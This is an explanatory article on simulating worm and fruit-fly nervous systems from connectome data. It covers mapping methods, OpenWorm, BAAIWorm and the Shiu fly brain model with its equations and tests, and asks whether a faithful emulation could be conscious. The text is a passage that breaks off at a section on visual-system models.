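# Simulated flies and worms built from real wiring diagrams, and whether they could be conscious

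## What are these simulations, and why do they raise a question about consciousness?

Simulations of a fruit fly's nervous system now run on home computers. Each program contains a simplified model of every nerve cell that researchers mapped in a real fly, usually well over a hundred thousand cells, and passes signals between them along the mapped connections. Similar programs exist for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 nerve cells. Some developers have also connected such a model to a simulated body, as the company Eon Systems did with its virtual fly.

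Ordinary hardware can run these simulations. A single graphics processor can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). A laptop also works, but slowly. The hobbyist who wrote *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* waited at least ten minutes for every five seconds of simulated time. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, fitted a model of a male fly's whole central nervous system onto one low-cost programmable chip, which took about 87 milliseconds on average to compute 100 milliseconds of activity. Ye says ordinary software models of the fly brain run 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time. The chip's speed doesn't show that the model behaves like a fly. Ye tested the chip by feeding pictures of handwritten digits to the model's visual neurons and training a separate classifier to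 name the digit from the activity that followed.

Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, point out that the map of a female fly's brain has fewer neurons and synapses than many artificial neural networks in everyday use. The lack of such a map held the field back for decades.

Within days of the newest map's release in September 2026, hobbyists had connected it to video games, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing a virtual fly. Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that virtual fly brains "are not conscious". He was referring to the models available that month. It is harder to say whether a much better model would be conscious, and the answer depends partly on what happens in a living fly.

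### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a nerve cell, with long thin branches that reach other neurons. It maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and if it rises past a threshold the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its branches. (Most of the worm's neurons do without spikes and signal through smoother changes in voltage.)

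Neurons meet at synapses. When a spike arrives at a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and shifts the receiving neuron's voltage. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. Two connected neurons usually share several synapses, typically fewer than ten in the female fly's brain, but Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, found one pair that shares more than 2,400. They expect a link with more synapses to be stronger, other things being equal, and modellers rely heavily on that assumption.

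Neurons also influence each other in ways that are harder to map. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows from one cell into the next without a chemical step. Neuromodulators such as dopamine can spread beyond a single synapse and change how groups of neurons respond to their inputs.

### How researchers make a connectome

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. Mineault describes it as a very large table, or matrix, in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. Most entries are zero, since most pairs of neurons never touch. A plus or minus sign can show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

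Mapping a connectome kills the animal, so the map shows one individual's wiring at a single moment. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible, and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) cut the brain and nerve cord of one female fly into 7,010 sections and imaged them with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses. Software then stacks the images into a three-dimensional volume.

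Next, a neural network traces each neuron through the sections. A neuron's branch appears in each section as a small closed outline among many others, and the network has to match it to the right outline in the next section, thousands of times, to recover the shape of the whole cell. Other networks locate the synapses and predict from their appearance which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

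The automatic tracing sometimes fuses two cells into one or loses a branch where the image is poor, and people have to find and fix these mistakes. For the female fly that Bates and colleagues mapped, 155 proofreaders worked for about three and a half years, a total of 38.6 person-years. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that their own map took around 33 person-years of work, and their proofreaders included citizen scientists.

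Even then the map has gaps. Proofreaders attach the sending sides of synapses to the right neuron far more often than the receiving sides, most of which sit on fine twigs that get disconnected during tracing. In the map by Dorkenwald and colleagues, 93.7% of the detected sending sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving sites do. Two strongly linked neurons share many synapses, so the map will usually show the link even if half of those synapses are missing. The gaps have more effect on a model that estimates the strength of a link from the synapse count, because the count will be too low by an amount that varies from place to place.

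Some gaps would remain even if the tracing were perfect. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that a connectome contains neither the dynamics of the neurons nor their modulation. Mineault lists the missing quantities as the current each synapse transfers, its delay, and the electrical properties of each cell. Dorkenwald and colleagues also had to leave out electrical synapses because identifying them requires higher-resolution images than theirs.

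### Three maps

The first connectome was the worm's. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which produced it, dates it to 1986 in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The worm has 302 neurons and, by the count Wang and colleagues use, roughly 6,702 synapses.

The second is FlyWire, which Dorkenwald and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2024. It maps the poppy-seed-sized brain of an adult female fruit fly and contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. That is about 460 times as many neurons as the worm has, and more than half of the fly's neurons lie entirely within the parts of the brain that process vision. FlyWire stops at the neck, so it includes only the upper ends of the roughly 1,300 descending neurons that carry commands from the brain to the ventral nerve cord. This cord is the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord and turns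 those commands into coordinated movement.

The third map, MaleCNS, covers one male fly's ventral nerve cord as well as its brain and contains roughly 166,700 neurons. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in *Cell* in September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Their October 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, reports that proofreading took 44 person-years and that 40.1% of the 312 million synaptic connections their software detected have both ends on a proofread neuron. That leaves about 125 million usable connections, the figure given in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026).

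The neck is intact in MaleCNS, so researchers can trace a path from the eye to a leg's motor neurons within a single animal. Earlier work had to match cells between one fly's brain and another's nerve cord. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential game changer, since a brain model can now send its commands through the fly's own motor circuits to a virtual body. MaleCNS is also the first map of a male brain, which matters less for simulation but allows a comparison between the sexes. Berg and colleagues found that cell types that exist in only one sex, or are shaped differently in each, make up 4.8% of the male's central brain and 2.4% of the female's, while the sensory and motor circuits are nearly the same.

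Bates and colleagues published BANC, their map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, in *Nature* three months before the male map, MaleCNS, appeared. The Cambridge laboratory's description of MaleCNS as the first fly brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck therefore needs qualification. MaleCNS is more thoroughly reconstructed, since only 18% of synapses in BANC have identified cells on both sides.

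### Simulation and emulation

A simulation reproduces some aspects of a system under simplifying assumptions. An emulation reproduces the system's causal workings in enough detail to behave as the original would in any situation. Zanichelli and colleagues take this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of that brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

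The running fly models fall between those two cases. Unlike the diary model, they have the inner wiring of the original, or a good part of it, but nearly everything else is assumed. In the model that Wang and colleagues ran, every neuron has the same threshold and time constants, every synapse has the same delay, and no connection ever changes in strength. The fly models are simulations in the sense above, and their makers generally describe them that way.

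Nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, specific proteins, neuromodulators and non-neuronal cells called glia as features whose importance is still poorly understood. They grade models on several scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the diversity of cell types, the capacity of connections to change and the treatment of neuromodulation. They define a "minimal brain emulation" as a baseline on those scales. A model that reaches the baseline qualifies only as a candidate, and its faithfulness is measured separately by comparing its predictions with the living animal.

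### Subjective experience

A creature has subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that creature. The wording goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" Tasting sugar or burning a hand feels like something to a person. A thermostat also responds to heat, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be one.

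Experience in this sense is different from intelligence. A chess program can beat every human player without anyone supposing that it has feelings. A newborn baby may well feel pain even though it can't solve any problems. Experience is also different from self-awareness, the capacity to think of oneself as an individual with a past and a point of view. An animal could feel hunger or warmth without ever thinking that it is the one feeling them. So someone who claims that a fly has experience is claiming rather little about its mental life, because that experience could be dim, brief and empty of thought.

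Computer models of nervous systems raise a worry that weather models don't, which is that they might have experiences. Nervous systems are the only things we know to be involved in producing experience, and these models copy the structure of one. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly set questions of consciousness aside, which is reasonable in a technical survey but doesn't resolve the worry.

The worry can be stated as an argument:

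1. Insects have subjective experience.
2. They have it because of certain features of their nervous systems, and anything else with those features would have it too.
3. A faithful emulation of an insect would have those features.
4. Therefore a faithful emulation of an insect would have subjective experience.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The first is a claim about animals, supported by evidence from insect brains and behaviour. The second and third have to be judged together, because both depend on what the "features" are. If they are the way signals combine to guide the animal's choices, an emulation has them by definition, and the dispute is then about whether that kind of organisation is enough for consciousness. That dispute involves functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised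 and not on what it is made of. If the features are instead properties of living cells, such as their chemistry or their need to keep themselves alive, a program that only represents those processes may lack them however accurate it is, in which case the third premise fails.

A weaker conclusion is that a faithful emulation has whatever experience the insect has, if any. This doesn't require the first premise, but it does require a slightly stronger version of the second, in which a system that shares the features in question with an insect has all the insect's experiences and no others. Someone who thinks flies feel nothing can accept this argument and conclude that an emulated fly would feel nothing either.

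The two conclusions therefore divide people differently. A biologist may be confident that bees feel pain but deny that any program could, because they think feeling requires a living body. A functionalist may hold that an emulated bee would be exactly as conscious as a real one without knowing whether bees are conscious. Better evidence about bees would help the functionalist decide whether the emulation is conscious, but it would not change the biologist's view of it.

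Neither conclusion applies unless the model is faithful. Laboratories can try to build a faithful model without settling any philosophical questions. They have had the most time to do this for the worm, whose wiring diagram is now forty years old.

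## Why is a worm with 302 neurons still hard to simulate?

Researchers were trying to simulate the whole worm well before OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began in 2011. According to OpenWorm's history of the field, a group at the University of Oregon planned a model with every neuron, every synapse and a full set of senses in about 1997, but finished only pieces of it. A Tokyo project of about 1998 released only an initial report. In about 2004 a group at Hiroshima University got a virtual worm to back away from a poke on the head. They didn't know how strong the connections between its neurons were, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to find strengths that produced the right response. Later modellers have also had to assume or fit these strengths.

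### OpenWorm

On 1 January 2010 the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to "simulate the whole C. elegans brain". A year later he, Matteo Cantarelli and Stephen Larson founded OpenWorm, a volunteer project with open code and data. It aimed to build the first detailed biophysical simulation of the worm, in which behaviour would arise from models of its cells. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that the project had more than 90 contributors from 16 countries and no central source of funding.

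The project's body simulator, Sibernetic, represents the worm and the fluid or gel around it as about 100,000 particles. At each time step it calculates how each particle pushes on its neighbours. When an activation signal makes a muscle contract, the soft body bends against its surroundings.

The nervous system comes from a second program, c302 (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018). Users choose which neurons to include and how much detail to give them. The simplest model, leaky integrate-and-fire, adds up inputs, loses charge over time and fires on reaching a threshold. The most detailed gives each neuron its real branching shape and several kinds of ion channel, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane. At every level of detail, all the neurons share one set of electrical properties. By default, c302 treats a synapse as inhibitory if the sending neuron releases the neurotransmitter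 GABA and as excitatory otherwise, and it sets the strength of each connection in proportion to its number of synapses.

To show what c302 could do, Gleeson and colleagues modelled forward crawling with 39 neurons and 96 muscles. Waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm, but the modellers supplied the rhythm by injecting regular pulses of current into the head muscles and the first two motor neurons in the chain. They also gave every synapse the same strength, assumed which synapses excite and which inhibit, and added links to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending. The example shows that such a chain of neurons can pass a rhythm along the body, but it doesn't explain where a real worm's rhythm comes from.

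In the combined model, c302 sends muscle signals to Sibernetic but gets nothing back, so the virtual worm's neurons receive no signal when its body touches something. Sarma and colleagues wrote that the connectome could drive movement in the simulated body, but that the level of detail at this stage was "inadequate for biological research". They particularly lacked data on ion channels. Researchers had electrical recordings for only a small minority of the worm's channel types, and the project was filling in the rest from similar channels in other animals.

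The running model had changed little by February 2026, when OpenWorm (2026) published a roadmap. It still had 302 identical neurons and one-way coupling, and the standard run simulated only 15 milliseconds. The roadmap lists the model's speed, curvature and wave frequency as within 15% of a real worm's. That is hard to accept, because even a fast-swimming worm takes about half a second to complete one cycle of bends, and the same document lists the software for comparing simulated and real movement as broken. The plan was to have 128 neuron types by September 2026 and a sense of touch by December, but none of the infrastructure tasks that had to come first had a named leader yet. OpenWorm now also maintains two shared tools, a toolbox that lets c302 use any of several worm connectomes and a prototype that uses language models to help constrain and check simulations.

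### BAAIWorm

In December 2024, Mengdi Zhao, Lei Ma and colleagues published a more complete model, BAAIWorm, in *Nature Computational Science*. They started from OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and three-dimensional body, then connected the brain and body in a closed loop, in which the brain model moves the body and the movement changes the brain model's sensory input.

They began by modelling single neurons. They divided each cell into compartments less than two micrometres long, so that the voltage could vary within the cell, and used 14 types of ion channel. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the team checked five representative neurons against patch-clamp recordings, which measure a cell's electrical behaviour through a fine glass pipette. The team set the parameters of the other neurons according to their functional groups.

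Next they joined the cells according to the connectome. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions in the model. The connectome didn't give the connection strengths, so the team fitted them. They used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens as a neuron becomes active, to find which neurons in a live worm tend to be active together. An optimisation program then adjusted the connections until the simulated neurons showed similar correlations. It could pick synaptic properties that didn't match the sending neuron's known neurotransmitter. Zanichelli and colleagues report a final mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 in the correlation between a pair of neurons, on a scale from −1 to 1.

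The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, and the simulation runs in real time because it simplifies the fluid forces on the body's surface. The team placed the virtual worm in a gradient of food concentration. The concentration at the worm's position drives the sensory neurons, the motor neurons drive the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration the worm senses. The worm zigzags towards food, roughly as a real one does. When the team removed the neurons' branches, or the synapses and gap junctions, the network's overall activity broke down and the worm no longer moved forward properly.

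BAAIWorm reproduces that one behaviour with 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, according to both Zanichelli and colleagues and Qian and colleagues. An announcement on the Peking University website, the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, instead describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron system. The model's connection strengths are also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings of undisturbed activity often can't single out one set of parameters, so quite different strengths might have matched the calcium data about as well.

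Qian and colleagues have since used the BAAIWorm circuit to control a robot arm. They left the circuit's connection strengths fixed and trained only the adapters that turn camera images into input for its sensory neurons and its motor-neuron voltages into arm movements. On a task that involved pushing a cup, the arm succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and in 15 or 16 of 20 when the researchers changed the lighting or otherwise disturbed the scene. Two standard robot controllers did slightly worse in normal conditions and much worse in most of the disturbed ones. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the worm circuit with a conventional neural network. However, they didn't test a version with the same detailed neurons but scrambled connections, so the benefit may come from the neuron models rather than the worm's wiring. The result also doesn't show that the circuit works like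 a worm's, since trained adapters can make a circuit useful in a body it never evolved for. *The digital sphinx* demonstrated this by using a worm connectome to make a virtual fly walk.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Modellers often write the current that neuron *j* sends into neuron *i* through chemical synapses in roughly this form:

$$I_{ij} = g_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,s_j(V_j)\,(E_{ij} - V_i)$$

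The connectome supplies only $A_{ij}$, the number of synapses. The strength of a single synapse is $g_{ij}$. The curve $s_j$ shows how much neurotransmitter the sending neuron releases at each voltage $V_j$. The last bracket contains the receiving neuron's voltage $V_i$ and the voltage $E_{ij}$ towards which the synapse pulls it. The value of $E_{ij}$ determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits.

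Inferring a connection's sign from its neurotransmitter, as c302 does, can give the wrong answer. The worm neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which c302's default rule treats as excitatory. But its target OLL has an acetylcholine receptor that admits chloride, which usually inhibits. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that activity in an OLL neuron fell when SAAD was stimulated on one side of the head. Some connections carry both excitatory and inhibitory signals. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a peptide.

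The curve $s_j$ matters more in a worm than in an animal whose neurons mostly spike. A modeller can describe a spiking neuron fairly well with a threshold and a few time constants, because it releases little transmitter between spikes. Most worm neurons signal by graded voltage, so they release varying amounts of transmitter all the time, and a small error in the curve affects everything downstream. A few worm neurons do fire calcium-dependent spikes, so one type of neuron model can't describe the whole animal. Patch-clamp recording can measure these properties, but only in one or a few cells at a time, and the experimenter must first immobilise the worm and cut it open.

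Even the synapse counts are less certain than they look. The 1986 diagram is a composite of several animals, including a larva and a male. Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much this variation matters for a simulation.

Other signals don't pass through synapses. Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that a neuron releases into the surrounding fluid. They drift through the tissue and act on any cell with a matching receptor, whether or not the two cells touch. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and researchers have identified 461 matching pairs. A connectome can't include these links because the images show no point of contact between the cells.

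### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues at Princeton University measured how much these omissions matter. They used a genetically engineered strain that Sharma, Randi and colleagues (2024) describe in *TWISP*. Every neuron in these worms makes a protein that activates the cell under light, another that glows in the presence of calcium, and coloured labels that help identify the cell. The researchers held each worm still, stimulated one neuron for a fraction of a second, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded over the next 30 seconds. They repeated this with other neurons for up to 40 minutes per worm.

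The resulting atlas combines data from 113 worms and includes 186 of the 188 neurons in the head. It covers 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of them, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. About 11% of these functional connections were inhibitory. A functional connection can run through several intermediate cells, since the experiment doesn't trace the signal's route.

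Directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other than distant ones were. But in a large share of directly connected pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably had no effect on the other. To account for signals spreading along every path, Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the connectome, estimating from gene expression whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and stimulated its neurons in the same way. Its predictions of the size of the responses had an $R^2$ below zero, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

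Wrong guesses about the strength and sign of the connections could have caused the mismatch, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measurements, using only the connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but stayed poor. This is the strongest evidence that tuning a connectome model may not be enough to make it accurate, although the fit relied on simplifying assumptions about how the neurons behave.

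They next tested 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts the release of neuropeptides and of some other transmitters that act outside synapses. These mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better. For example, the neuron RID has few outgoing synapses and no direct link to the neurons URX, ADL and AWB, yet all three responded strongly when the researchers stimulated RID. These responses were weak or absent in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, and their signals travelled about as fast as the others. Some neuropeptides in the worm act in under a second, although biologists usually think of them as slow modulators that adjust a circuit over minutes or hours. Modellers may therefore need to include them from the start rather than add them later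 as a refinement.

The atlas was measured in engineered worms that are unhealthy and crawl at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Stimulating one neuron at a time also can't reveal effects that need two or more active inputs. Still, the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in a separate set of unstimulated worms better than either the synapse counts or the connectome-based simulation did. The peptides may act quickly partly because they have only a short distance to drift in a worm. Randi and colleagues suggest that larger brains, such as those of mammals, may limit this kind of signalling.

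### Fitting models to recordings, and plans to record more

Some modellers now start with recordings of neural activity and use the wiring as a constraint. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models the neurons that switch a worm between crawling forwards and reversing. The researchers took calcium recordings from 22 worms, subtracted the activity they could attribute to gap junctions and to the cells' own dynamics, and used regression to find the synaptic strengths that best explained the rest. They then averaged these strengths across worms. In the published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, they stimulated the simulated neurons one by one and compared the responses with the Princeton atlas. This is a better test than matching the recordings again, though it involves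 only a small core of neurons.

In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks, with no biophysics built in, to predict a worm's next moment of brain activity from the moments before. With recordings from 284 worms, the networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the model would predict only the brain's spontaneous activity and would not account for what the worm senses or does.

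OpenWorm plans to test its model against the Princeton atlas. Under the 2026 roadmap, developers would reject any change that brings the correlation between simulated and measured functional connections below 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would still leave about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

The most ambitious proposal came from Gal Haspel and colleagues in 2023. As Zanichelli and colleagues summarise it, the plan is to stimulate the worm's cells systematically, record the effects to work out the input-output function of every neuron, and then simulate the animal's full range of behaviour. This would mean extending the Princeton approach to the whole body and to many more combinations of inputs. No existing dataset covers even 90% of the worm's neurons at once. One of the largest sets of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 60 animals and 150 head neurons, measured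 less than twice a second.

Zanichelli and colleagues suggest further projects, including a connectome with high enough resolution to show gap junctions reliably, connectomes of 100 individual worms to measure how much the wiring varies, and automated imaging of many moving worms. They also want better tools for watching neuropeptides act in a living animal, and datasets that combine wiring, activity and behaviour. Worms are cheap to keep and model, so most of the cost would come from experiments. Haspel's group expects to need thousands of hours of experiments, but as of the 2025 survey it had not published a more specific figure or a funding plan.

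## How does a fly's wiring diagram become a running brain model?

Fly modellers, like worm modellers, have to fill in what the wiring diagram leaves out. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the crudest method in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They gave every neuron in the FlyWire map the same properties, set the strength of each connection from its synapse count, and adjusted only one number. Mineault calls models of this kind "YOLO sims". Even so, the model usually predicted correctly which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with.

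*A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier spiking model of 20,089 neurons. Its makers had far less data and had to predict the connections from images of separate cells. They used the model to simulate a brain at rest. With FlyWire, Shiu and colleagues could stimulate a particular set of sensory neurons and follow the activity to a motor neuron.

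### The equations

The model tracks two quantities for each neuron $i$. One is its voltage, $v_i$. The other, $g_i$, is the combined effect of the signals that have recently reached it, also in millivolts. Between spikes they follow these equations:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

The first equation pulls the voltage towards $V_{\text{rest}} + g_i$. If no signals arrive, $g_i$ is zero and the voltage leaks back to its resting level. The second makes the effect of past signals fade. When another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps after a short delay:

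$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + \sigma_j\,W\,A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, $W$ is the effect of one synapse, and $\sigma_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Neuron $i$ fires when its voltage reaches the threshold. The voltage then returns to rest, $g_i$ returns to zero, and the neuron can't respond for about two milliseconds.

| Parameter | Value for every neuron |
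|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, $T$ | 20 ms |
| Decay time of synaptic input, $\tau$ | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Unresponsive period after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Effect of one synapse, $W$ | 0.275 mV |

All but the last value come from earlier models or recordings. Shiu and colleagues used the feeding circuit to set $W$, the free parameter, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis.

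The signs come from the neurotransmitter predictions that accompany the map. Software classifies each of a neuron's output sites separately, and the results can conflict. Shiu and colleagues therefore count a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appear to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. Most of the excitatory neurons release acetylcholine. The 7% of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine also count as excitatory, although this describes the effects of those chemicals poorly.

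Treating glutamate as inhibitory is riskier because it can excite or inhibit neurons in a fly, and about 24% of the neurons release it. When the researchers made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-positive rate in their largest experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

### How many synapses does it take to fire a neuron?

A resting neuron is 7 mV below its threshold. If each synapse simply raised the voltage by 0.275 mV, 26 synapses delivering a spike at the same moment would be enough to reach the threshold, since 7 ÷ 0.275 is about 25.5.

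But in the equations the 0.275 mV goes into $g_i$, and the voltage only drifts towards its new target while $g_i$ is fading. Suppose a volley of spikes raises $g_i$ to $g_0$. With no leak, the voltage would eventually rise by $g_0\tau/T$, a quarter of $g_0$, and it would take 102 synapses to reach the threshold. With the leak, solving the two equations gives

$$v_i(t) - V_{\text{rest}} = \frac{g_0}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right)$$

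with $t$ in milliseconds. The voltage peaks after about 9 ms, at only 16% of $g_0$. To gain 7 mV, the neuron needs a $g_0$ of about 44 mV, which takes 162 synapses.

Two connected neurons typically share fewer than ten synapses, so a single spike from one neuron will rarely make another fire. Eighteen neurons with nine synapses each would have to spike almost together to do that. Sustained firing is more effective because new input arrives before the old has faded. At 100 spikes a second, about 51 synapses keep the average input high enough to reach the firing threshold, and somewhat fewer can be enough when spikes happen to bunch together.

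These numbers all depend on $W$, the model's one hand-picked constant. To test how much its value matters, Shiu and colleagues raised and lowered it by 30%, adjusting the sensory input to compensate. The share of correct predictions fell only from 91% to 88% with the higher value and to 85% with the lower one. But the lower value made it much harder for water-sensing neurons to activate MN9.

### Testing the model on feeding and grooming

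Feeding suits this kind of test because FlyWire contains the whole route from the taste neurons to the motor neurons of the proboscis. To simulate a taste, the researchers made the relevant taste neurons fire at random moments at a chosen average rate. They ran each experiment 30 times, for one simulated second each time, and recorded which other neurons fired. Neurons in the model are silent by default, so the stimulus causes all the activity.

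When the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fired 200 times a second, 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons responded, including MN9 and other proboscis motor neurons. The MN9 on the opposite side responded more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards the food. The researchers then shuffled the connection strengths and made the sugar neurons fire 100 times a second. MN9 became active in 1 of 100 shuffled networks, compared with every run of the original.

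Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. The model was less accurate at predicting which neurons are necessary, correctly identifying three of the five types that living flies need for a normal response to sugar.

In a broader test, Shiu and colleagues used optogenetics, a technique that genetically engineers chosen neurons to respond to light. They activated 106 cell types from the fly's feeding centre, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them moved the proboscis. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not activate MN9, 4 also moved it. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 92, since only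 14 types had any effect. More impressively, the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm.

A more surprising prediction was about taste neurons that carry the receptor Ir94e. Earlier work suggested that these neurons attract flies to mildly salty food, but in the model they suppressed MN9 unless the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers then activated them in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a strong one. Bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both, also as predicted. This is better evidence than the recovery of known cell types, because the prediction contradicted the existing view and came before the experiment.

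The model also predicted that the responses to water and sugar share much of their circuitry. In the model, six neurons looked necessary for the response to water, and silencing five of them in living flies reduced it. Five other neurons responded to water in the model but looked unnecessary for the response, and four of them turned out to be unnecessary in living flies.

Grooming gave a more independent test, because the researchers had used feeding to set $W$. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons at the base of the antennae detect movement. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that can trigger grooming. The first group connects through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Both would be expected to activate aBN1 based on these counts, but in the model only the first group did so strongly. Calcium imaging in flies gave the same result. The second group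 also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, and removing their influence in the model allowed the second group to activate it. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

Experiments confirmed 91% of the 164 predictions tested. Without the screen of 106 cell types, where most answers were an easy "no", the figure is 84%, or about 49 out of 58. That is still a strong result for a model with one adjustable number, but it comes from two circuits that biologists already knew well.

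### Where the 91% and 95% figures come from

Both figures circulated widely in March 2026, when Eon Systems announced its virtual fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". He credited this to the connections, their synapse counts, their signs and a leaky integrate-and-fire model, which are the ingredients Shiu and colleagues used. The number matches the accuracy of their 164 predictions. Those predictions came from a brain model without a body, and many concerned whether a particular neuron would respond or activate another, so their accuracy doesn't measure how closely Eon's fly behaves like a real one.

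The 95% figure appears in a post by Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", as quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Shiu and colleagues give no such overall score. The figure most likely comes from their screen, since 101 out of 106 is 95.3%. Futurism applied it to the motor behaviour of "the simulated fly", although the 2024 study simulated only a brain.

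The neuron counts differ because the map kept growing. Shiu and colleagues used an earlier release of FlyWire with 127,400 proofread neurons, which their abstract gives as "more than 125,000". The finished map that Dorkenwald and colleagues described has 139,255. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) attributes approximately 140,000 neurons to the Shiu model, which is closer to the finished map's count than to the 127,400 in the 2024 simulation.

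### Training the unknown parameters

In the Shiu model, a synapse in the eye has the same strength as one in the feeding centre. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring fixed but let the strength of a synapse depend on which types of cell it joins. They then used machine learning to find the strengths.

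They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. It consists of many nearly identical columns, one for each facet of the eye, so they combined partial maps of the region into a standard pattern and repeated it across 721 columns. The result has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The weight of the connection from neuron $j$, of type $a$, to neuron $i$, of type $b$, is

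$$w_{ij} = \sigma_{ab}\,\alpha_{ab}\,A_{ij}$$

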